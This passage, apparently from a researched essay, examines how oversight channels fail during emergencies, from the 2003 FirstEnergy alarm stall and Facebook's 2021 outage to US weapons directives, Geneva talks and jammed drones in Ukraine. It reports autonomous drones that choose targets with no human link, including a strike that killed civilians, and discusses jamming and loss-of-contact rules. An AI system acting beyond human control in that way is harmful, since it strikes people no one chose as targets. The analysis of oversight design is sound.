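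If the failures were unrelated to the emergencies, we would expect the display to be down for only 0.1 per cent of those 10 hours, or 36 seconds. Four hours is 400 times as long. Yet nobody would suspect a problem from watching the display on ordinary days. Outside the emergencies, it is down for 4.76 hours out of 8,750, so it works about 99.95 per cent of the time, slightly better than its average for the year.

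Tool failures and emergencies often coincide because one causes the other or something else, such as a storm, causes both. An emergency generates many messages, which can overwhelm the software or people handling them. At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled after voltages had begun to fall but well before any line touched a tree. The task force did not establish that the strain on the grid caused the stall, so the timing may have been bad luck.

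Emergencies are usually too rare for a company to measure this figure from experience. It can run drills that subject the channel to the load and damage of a real emergency, but drills can only test for failures someone has thought of, as Facebook discovered in 2021.

### Facebook's engineers lose their network

On 4 October 2021 Facebook disappeared from the internet. The next day, Facebook (2021) explained on its engineering blog how this happened and why the repair took so long.

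Facebook's data centres communicate over a backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a company spokesman had nothing to add to the published account.

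An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run name servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use. If a name server cannot reach the data centres, it stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet. This loss-of-contact rule is sensible when a single site has a fault, because users are then sent to a healthy site. But on 4 October every site lost contact at once, so all the name servers stopped announcing their locations and nobody could find them, even though they were still running.

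Unlike the operators in Ohio, Facebook's engineers knew almost immediately that something was badly wrong, but they had difficulty acting on it. They normally reached the data centres over the network that had just failed. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they depended on the name servers.

Large networks usually have a separate "out-of-band" network that lets engineers manage equipment when the main one is down. Facebook's was down as well, and the company did not explain why in its published account. A shared dependence seems likely, since two unrelated failures at the same moment would be a remarkable coincidence.

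This left only local control, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to find the fault and restart the systems by hand. Precautions against intruders delayed them, because the buildings are hard to enter and the company had deliberately made the equipment inside difficult to alter, even for someone with physical access.

Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and even after engineers restored the connection, a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone, but it regularly ran "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and this experience helped its engineers bring services back gradually.

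Facebook's engineers therefore knew about the failure but had lost most of their ability to fix it, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had working controls but did not know they needed them. Facebook's position was also safer because its platforms stopped when the network failed, so the engineers' delay mainly prolonged an outage. The Ohio grid kept running, and each minute of delay allowed the overload to grow.

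### Why a backup may add so little

A second channel would give excellent protection if the two channels failed independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each channel fails in 1 per cent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in one emergency in ten thousand.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a common power supply. That cause disables both channels in 0.1 per cent of emergencies. Each channel also fails separately in 0.9 per cent of emergencies, and these separate failures coincide in about 0.008 per cent (0.9 per cent of 0.9 per cent). Both channels therefore fail in about 0.11 per cent of emergencies, roughly eleven times the figure for independent channels.

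Reliability engineers use a formula of this kind, known as the beta-factor model. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *β* is the share of its failures that also disable the other, the chance of losing both is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 0.01, the first term outweighs the second even when *β* is only 0.1. Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would reduce the total only from about 0.11 to 0.10 per cent. Keeping two channels and halving *β* to 0.05 would reduce it to about 0.06 per cent. Money is therefore often better spent on separating two channels than on buying a third.

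FirstEnergy's second server would have been a real backup if a fan had broken or a disk had burnt out. But the stalled program moved to the backup along with everything else, so *β*, the share of failures common to both servers, was effectively 1 for that fault, and the backup lasted only thirteen minutes. Any emergency control, including one that halts AI agents, raises the same question of whether it runs on the equipment it may need to stop.

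### What the grid rules now require

In 2003 NERC's standards were voluntary. The task force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC to write and enforce standards in the United States, and the standards FERC approves are now enforceable.

NERC's rule on backup control centres, EOP-008-2 (*Loss of Control Center Functionality*), covers the organisations that run transmission systems, those that balance supply and demand, and the reliability coordinators that oversee whole regions. Each must have a plan for losing its main control centre and be able to have the backup fully working within two hours. The backup needs its own arrangements for monitoring, communications, power and security, and the main and backup functions must not depend on each other. Every year the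 organisation must test the plan, measure how long the changeover takes, and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

Two further standards deal with the failure that FirstEnergy suffered. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, or TOP-010-1, requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that notifies their staff when the alarm processor fails. IRO-018-1(i) imposes the same duty on reliability coordinators. Canadian provinces adopt the standards through their own regulators, and the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *reliability standards* list, which has entries up to August 2026, still includes all three. ReliabilityFirst reminded companies in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) that a revised cybersecurity standard for communication links between control centres took effect on 1 July 2026.

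The alarm monitor would probably have mattered more in Ohio than a second control centre. Only 112 minutes passed between the last alarm and the start of the cascade, so a company that took the full two hours to change over would still have been doing so when the cascade began. EOP-008-2 requires a plan for managing risk during the changeover, but a company won't start changing over until it knows that something has failed, and the monitor provides that knowledge. The monitor must keep working when the alarm program stalls, or it will also fail to warn operators.

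### Is it worth the money?

A second control centre needs a building, equipment and trained staff for an emergency that may never happen. One could reasonably object that few activities outside critical services can justify the expense. Even NERC's grid standard makes concessions to cost. It lets transmission operators and balancing authorities contract for backup services instead of building their own centre. It also doesn't require anyone to have a third facility for periods when one of the two is unexpectedly out of service, or is closed for up to two weeks of planned work.

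The objection is right about many cases. Take an invented example in which an organisation faces one emergency a year, and a second channel costing $50,000 a year reduces the chance of losing all oversight during it from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. If an unsupervised emergency would cost a warehouse $100,000, the second channel prevents an average of $890 of damage a year and is a waste of money. If the emergency would cost $4 billion, the lowest estimate for the United States in 2003, the same channel prevents an average of about $36 million a year. The decision to add a second channel should therefore depend on the size of the possible harm, whether or not a law classes the service as critical.

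However, a company that weighs only its own losses will buy too little protection when outsiders bear the harm. FirstEnergy would have had to pay for better equipment and training, while much of the cost of the blackout fell on people in New York and Ontario who were not its customers. This gap is a good reason for the law to set a minimum level of protection.

Facebook judged that everyday protection against intruders was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That choice is defensible for a service that stops when it fails, but it would be much harder to defend for a machine that keeps moving while engineers wait to be let into the building. If a machine has a safe state, a rule that stops it when contact is lost may protect people more cheaply than a second channel.

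The cost objection is weakest against measures that only reveal a failure. A heartbeat signal, a clock showing the age of the data and a test alarm after each repair cost little compared with a second control centre. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the server at 3:08, three minutes after the first line failed and almost an hour before the cascade. If they had phoned the control room to ask whether it was receiving alarms, both sides could have learned that it was not.

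## Rules for weapons that lose contact: the US directive and the United Nations talks

Armed drones can also lose contact with their operators, and unlike the machines in Ohio and at Facebook, they could then attack someone. For ten years, the US Department of Defense had a written rule about what armed drones must not do after losing contact. The rule appeared in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the rule.

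Both versions classify weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system should attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and neither uses the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats explained in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

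### The 2012 clause

The clause covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a drone that carries missiles. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Under the clause, if an operator selected a truck and the drone's radio link then failed, the drone could still attack that truck. It could not attack a second truck that pulled up nearby, even if the two looked alike. The clause only barred a weapon that relied on people to select its targets from selecting new ones itself after losing contact. It did not require the drone to stop, land or fly home.

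Engineers could test such a rule by cutting the link, showing the weapon a new target and watching what it did. They would have had more trouble testing it on a "degraded" link, because the directive did not define the word. Someone had to decide, for example, whether the rule applied to a link that still worked but delivered only one picture every ten seconds.

A weapon that did not meet the clause's terms could still go ahead if the department's heads of policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive most of that review's requirements.

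### What the 2023 version has instead

The 2023 version has no specific rule for weapons that lose contact, but other provisions partly serve the same purpose. Senior officials must now review any weapon that has an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. If designers program the drone to hunt for other trucks when its radio fails, they have given it an autonomous mode and need approval, as they would have under the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official working on the policy, was therefore right about drones like this one when he told Breaking Defense that the new directive "doesn't change the approval requirements".

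The two versions differ more for a drone that attacks the second truck by mistake, perhaps because its software confuses the two trucks when the operator's corrections stop arriving. Nobody intended this behaviour, so it does not count as an autonomous mode. The designers would arguably have broken a specific rule in the 2012 version, but under the 2023 version they have only a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

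Both versions of the directive list "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, along with jamming, coding errors and human error. The 2023 version also explains what minimising failure means. Designers must reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they need not seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

This addition is reasonable but incomplete. A weapon is safest if it never fires, but an enemy could easily sink a ship whose defences shut down whenever a link dropped. However, the directive sets no figure for an acceptable level, whether or not the weapon is in contact. The officials who review each weapon have to set that level, and the public will rarely learn what it is.

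The 2023 US directive is stricter than the 2012 version about weapons that cannot complete an attack as their commander intended. Both versions require such a weapon to end the attack or turn to its operator. The 2012 provision mentioned only the time frame of the attack, while the 2023 provision adds the geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. The 2012 text also required the weapon to "seek" more input from its operator before continuing, whereas the 2023 text requires it to "obtain" that input. A weapon with a dead radio could keep seeking input indefinitely under the old wording. Under the new wording it must end the attack because it cannot obtain any, though the drafters may not have had this case in mind.

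However, this provision applies when a weapon cannot keep within its limits, whereas the old clause applied when it lost contact. Suppose the drone may operate for one hour inside a square ten kilometres wide. If its radio fails and the truck drives out of the square, the drone must let the truck go. If the truck stays inside and the hour is not up, losing contact makes no difference under this provision.

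The department gave no reason in the directive for dropping the clause, and officials described the revision in general terms. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon article carried by ASDNews, cited advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and in the security environment. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". The drafters may have thought the clause redundant or inconvenient, but both explanations are guesses.

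Whatever the reason, the directive no longer contains a clear requirement that a test could show a weapon had met or failed. The loss is limited, because weapons designed to choose their own targets when out of contact still need senior approval, and geographic limits now apply to weapons of every kind.

### Supervised weapons

Some autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches, ready to stop them. The US directive defines these "operator-supervised" weapons as ones designed to let operators end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". It also lists poor communications as a cause of failure. Read together, these provisions imply that the Pentagon already requires operators to be able to stop such weapons when communications are poor, though the directive does not say so explicitly.

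Designers may find that hard to achieve at a distance. The 2012 version let supervised weapons skip the senior review if they defended a base with people in it, or if they were on board a crewed vehicle or ship and defended it. Someone was therefore likely to be near the weapon, so local control was at least possible. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked defences, whose weapons may be far from the base they protect, and to weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. All the exempt weapons may attack only equipment, not people.

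An unmanned vessel has nobody aboard to shut off its weapons by hand. If the operator's view of the attack and the command to cease fire share one satellite link, an enemy attacking the vessel has a strong reason to attack the link too. The designers can add a second, separate link or program the weapon to cease fire when it loses contact. The navy could lose the vessel if it ceases fire, but it can accept that risk more easily than it could with a destroyer, because there is no crew aboard.

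### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over force. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the department met its deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest available for comparison.

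The memorandum does not mention lost contact. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It also requires them to be robust, meaning able to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Only the definition of robustness refers to such conditions, so officials could follow both definitions to the letter and buy a weapon that keeps fighting through a communications failure without asking whether anyone could still correct it.

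Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The aim is understandable, since troops could die if a supplier withdrew a tool during a battle. But it also means the supplier cannot shut the system down as a last resort, so it is more important that the military's own means of stopping it work.

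### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of the directive into law in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself, as it did in 2023, but only Congress could change the rules once they were law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, while setting out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation. They would also have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

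The provision closest to the problem of lost contact requires "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". A ship's crew could use such a mechanism by hand, but manual control of a drone 300 kilometres away depends on a radio link, and no mechanism on the drone can provide it when that link fails. The department would need a backup link, or a drone that breaks off and waits until contact returns. Liang lists no separate requirement for lost communications, so the department might well have to decide what "fail-safe" means in that case.

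Two less conspicuous provisions of the bill could matter as much. One would have the Pentagon's testing office, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. That ought to include enemies who interfere with communications. The other provision would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses across all the armed forces, which might show how often oversight channels work when needed.

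The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter. It tells the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more of the detail to the department. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have debated international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

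The convention's group of government experts agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are set in advance, so they need no working link. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had gone further in 2021, calling for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended similar limits, together with human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". Intervention needs a link unless someone is beside the weapon. A treaty that contained both kinds of requirement would therefore have to specify what a weapon does when the link fails and only the preset limits still apply.

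The experts adopted another report in September 2026, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference discussed the subject in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026) gives a detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and openly sides with those who want a treaty. He calls the September report heavily watered down. At the conference, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

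Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and in an earlier paper it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but by his own account Russia rejected the wording in the final hours, while the United States had helped to weaken earlier drafts.

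Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president took the matter to the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president* that people must stay in control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology the two sides use.

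The mandate leaves the content of the instrument open, so any international rule on lost contact will have to come out of the next two years of talks. The drafters could model a rule on the convention's own landmine protocol, as amended in 1996. It covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, which nobody can call back. At least 90 per cent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in every thousand mines scattered still works after 120 days.

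The backup is typically a battery that the mine needs in order to explode and that eventually runs down. An emergency stop that needs a constant current works on the same principle. Thirty days would be far too long for a weapon that moves around looking for targets, but the protocol shows that governments can agree on how often a weapon's built-in limits may fail when nobody is in contact with it.

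### A missile that nobody can call back

Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave reasons to doubt that losing contact matters much in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Soldiers have always used weapons that they could not control after release, such as artillery shells and the many guided missiles that steer themselves to the target with no link to the person who fired them. Yet most people would say that a human controlled those attacks. If so, control cannot require the ability to intervene after launch.

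Horowitz and Scharre propose a standard that such weapons can meet, because all of its requirements can be satisfied before launch. The operator must make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon properly, and the operator must have had proper training.

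A missile built without a radio and an otherwise identical one whose radio breaks just after launch behave in the same way from then on. If the first is under human control, it seems odd to say the second is not, just because its makers tried to let the operator contact it after launch.

An operator firing a missile that has no radio knows the decision is final and will wait for a clear view of the target. An operator who expects to be able to cancel may fire earlier, from farther away or on weaker information, planning to check again on the way. If the radio then fails, the strike depends only on that weaker initial decision. A commander can avoid this by launching a weapon only if the launch would be justified without a radio. This strict rule would prevent some attacks that would have gone well, but an operator who follows it loses little when the link fails.

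The argument is sound for a weapon sent against a chosen target. The operator has looked at a particular truck and decided to destroy it, and the missile only has to reach it. Losing contact still creates a risk, because nobody could divert the missile if a school bus pulled up beside the truck. That risk is small for a flight of thirty seconds, and soldiers have long accepted it.

A weapon that searches for its target is different because nobody has decided at launch which object it will hit. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars. It is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. A crew can launch it knowing that it will attack a radar, but not which one or who will be standing nearby. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the crew may not know enough about the target. A live link could make up for this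 by letting someone look at the radar before the attack, but if the link fails, the weapon attacks a target that no person has chosen.

The Pentagon makes a similar distinction for "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target with a sensor, or seeker, that switches on after launch. It counts them as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. That chance depends heavily on the size of the area searched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile is aimed at one enemy ship, and that other ships are spread at random over the sea, on average one per 1,000 square kilometres. A seeker that covers 10 square kilometres has about a 99 per cent chance of detecting no other ship. If the same weapon searches 1,000 square kilometres for the same target, the chance falls to 37 per cent, so it will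 probably have to distinguish the enemy ship from at least one other without an operator's help.

A weapon that searches for targets can still be under human control, as the example of a ship's briefly activated anti-missile gun shows. But some weapons that users cannot call back are widely rejected. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which can stay active for years and explode under whoever steps on them. Mines are as unreachable as a missile in flight, but they differ in that nobody chooses their victims.

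In practice, an attack on a chosen target can turn into a search while the weapon is on its way. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may look for them one by one. If the tanks drive at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After one minute, the area would have been less than one square kilometre.

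According to Just Security, the directive is unclear on how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. Under the 2023 version, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks but not a general class or model of tank, so an operator cannot select every tank in the area. But the directive does not settle whether a formation that has scattered is still the same group.

A sensible test is whether a person or sensor has kept track of the tanks since the operator selected them. If the aircraft has followed each tank to its hiding place and passed its position to the drones, the tanks are still the operator's targets. If the drones arrive at an empty field and search for anything that resembles a tank, they are making a new selection. An operator with a working link can look at each tank and select it again, but if the link had failed, the 2012 clause would have required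 the swarm to hold its fire unless senior officials had approved a weapon that would fire anyway.

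## Armed drones under radio jamming

In Ukraine, pilots of armed drones routinely lose contact with their aircraft. Russia and Ukraine each build drones by the million, and both have filled the front with jammers, transmitters that drown out the radio signals between pilots and drones. Engineers on both sides have responded with various rules for what a drone does when it loses contact, and have built some drones that operate without any contact with a pilot.

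### How a jammer cuts off the pilot

The most common strike drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot steers the drone into its target by watching the camera's video. One radio link carries the video to the pilot, who loses epistemic access without it. Another link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and if it fails, the pilot loses causal power.

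The drone's receiver has to pick out the pilot's commands from other signals on the same frequency. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the jammer is 50 times closer, so its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger. The video receiver is next to the pilot, far from that jammer, so the video may last longer than the control link. But the drone descends as it attacks, and a hill or building can then block the video even without jamming.

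The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The report describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

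A portable jammer leaves a drone's radio link intact for most of the flight and breaks it near the target, so the link is far less available when it is needed than it is on average over the flight. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

### What automatic guidance adds

According to Euromaidan Press' 2025 summary of a *Forbes* article, jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets. In 2024 a Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor put drones' hit rate at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots, and named jamming as the main problem. Operators who spoke to CSIS gave lower rates of 10 to 15 per cent for most missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots.

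The usual remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software on the drone then uses the camera to steer the rest of the way. The drone needs no radio signal after that, so a jammer beside the target has little effect. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module that costs between $50 and $100.

CSIS's interviewees said that automatic guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the number of drones needed per hit from about seven to one or two. These figures are estimates, not trial results, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. A National Guard drone commander quoted by Euromaidan Press reported mixed results from field tests. Still, even half the claimed gain would triple a hit rate of 15 per cent. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones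 Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without automatic guidance.

Only about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had such guidance in 2024. The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found a basic version on every mass-produced model of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood.

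### Rules that leave the target to a person

Under the most cautious loss-of-contact rules, the drone abandons the attack. Many commercial drones fly back to their take-off point when they lose the controller's signal. This saves the aircraft, but the drone must know where it is, and jammers often block satellite navigation as well. A drone can also circle until contact returns, but its battery is limited and the enemy may shoot it down. Under either rule, the drone attacks nothing unless someone makes a further decision after launch.

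VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a less cautious rule for the flight to the target area. When the signal weakens, the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. The pilot then takes over again and looks for a target, so the software does not choose what the drone attacks.

Other drones continue to a target that a person has already chosen. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that explodes on impact, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. An operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The operator therefore chose one particular object to strike, shortly before impact.

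Terminal guidance does not always preserve that decision. The Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not identify the object. If the chosen truck passed behind a bus, the software could start following the bus. A pilot with a working link might correct the mistake.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and "identify and prioritize targets" with their cameras. If so, a person chose a group of targets during the mission, and software may have chosen which of them to hit. Leaving that choice to software matters little when the group contains only parked bombers, but it would matter a great deal for a line of vehicles on a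 public road.

### Drones that search alone

Russia's V2U strike drone can search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). If this is right, people choose only where to send the drone and what kinds of object its software should look for, and they do so before take-off, much as a crew launching a Harpy does.

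According to CSIS, V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio warfare expert, told Mezha that investigators had found at least three drones without a modem, and that there was nothing left to jam. Nobody could have chosen a target for those drones once they were in flight.

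The evidence is weaker for an attack in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled above a crowd of vehicles and civilians, and then dived. CSIS treats this as the drones selecting their own targets. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

The design has since changed again. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that a V2U found in February 2026 carried a new kind of modem. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest.

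The evidence about Libya is more disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its strike missions. The lack of a data link does not prove that the drones chose their targets, because an operator could have selected a vehicle before contact ended, as with the Switchblade.

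A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says the Molniya drone used in the strike was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target.

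The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). This account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, although New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones. Ukraine, too, is testing AI that selects targets independently. Its tests are in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from them.

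### Protecting the link instead

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so radio jamming cannot disrupt them, and the pilot can choose a target late and still call off the attack in the last second. This design preserves more of the pilot's control than any other in use.

Control by cable also has the shortest reach. A radio-controlled Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres, while Russian military bloggers quoted by the Institute for the Study of War claimed ranges of 20 and 40 kilometres for versions with a cable. The cable's weight leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight. Cables can snag or snap, so even these drones need a rule for what to do when they lose contact.

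Another way to protect the channel is a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others. If the enemy shoots one down, the signal takes another route. UNITED24 Media's *Russian real-time guided drones destroy home of Ukrainian EW expert Flash* reports that Russia used such a network to direct an attack on Beskrestnov's home in real time. The network still relies on powerful antennas to connect the drones with operators in Russia, so losing those antennas could cut off many drones at once.

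Ukraine's forces rely on thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly because it resists jamming. On the night of 24 July 2025, an internal software failure disrupted Starlink around the world for two and a half hours. Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that Starlink was "down across the entire front".

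According to Polskie Radio, one drone commander said his unit had postponed several missions. Brovdi said other missions went ahead without live video, and that crews used strike drones for reconnaissance. He did not say whether pilots lost their video or only the commanders who normally watch the feeds did. Many FPV pilots have a direct radio link to the drone, so in some units the pilot may have seen the target while the officer responsible for the attack did not.

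Brovdi called for more varied means of communication. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that relying on cloud services was a "huge risk" and that armies should move to local links that work without the internet. Local links are easier for an enemy to jam, but a single software fault is less likely to disable them all.

### The dilemma, and whether advance limits solve it

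If a drone must give up its attack when it loses contact, the enemy can protect a tank with a jammer that costs far less than the tank. If the drone may instead search for a target on its own, the jammer no longer protects the tank, but it still cuts off the operator. The enemy can then decide when people control the weapon, and may exploit this by setting out decoys.

Terminal guidance avoids the dilemma whenever the pilot can see the target before the link breaks. One Ukrainian system locks on from a kilometre away. If the jammer has a range of 300 metres, the pilot has 700 metres of flight to choose a target, or about 25 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A jammer that covers a whole district may break the link before the pilot can recognise a target. The argument for letting drones search alone therefore depends on these wider jammers. The high hit rates do not support it, because people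 chose the targets in those attacks.

Advance control might make it acceptable for a drone to search for targets if people limit the target, area and time. A limit on targets again depends on the drone's software recognising them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that software can readily tell armoured vehicles and howitzers from other objects, but that both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport.

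Suppose, with invented numbers, that software correctly flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 20 civilian vehicles for every military one, about half of the flagged vehicles will be civilian. In an area with equal numbers of each, 5 per cent will be. A flagged vehicle is therefore about ten times as likely to be civilian on the road, so the choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software.

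A limit on area has its own weakness because the drone must be able to locate itself. A jammer that blocks both satellite navigation and the command link can cut off the operator and make it harder to keep the drone inside the area. A drone can instead locate itself by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, as the one in Zaporizhzhia apparently did, but smoke, snow or fresh damage may make the match unreliable.

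A time limit needs only a clock, or a battery that runs down. But the V2U's battery lets it fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, so it can travel up to 60 kilometres. A five-minute limit would reduce that to five kilometres.

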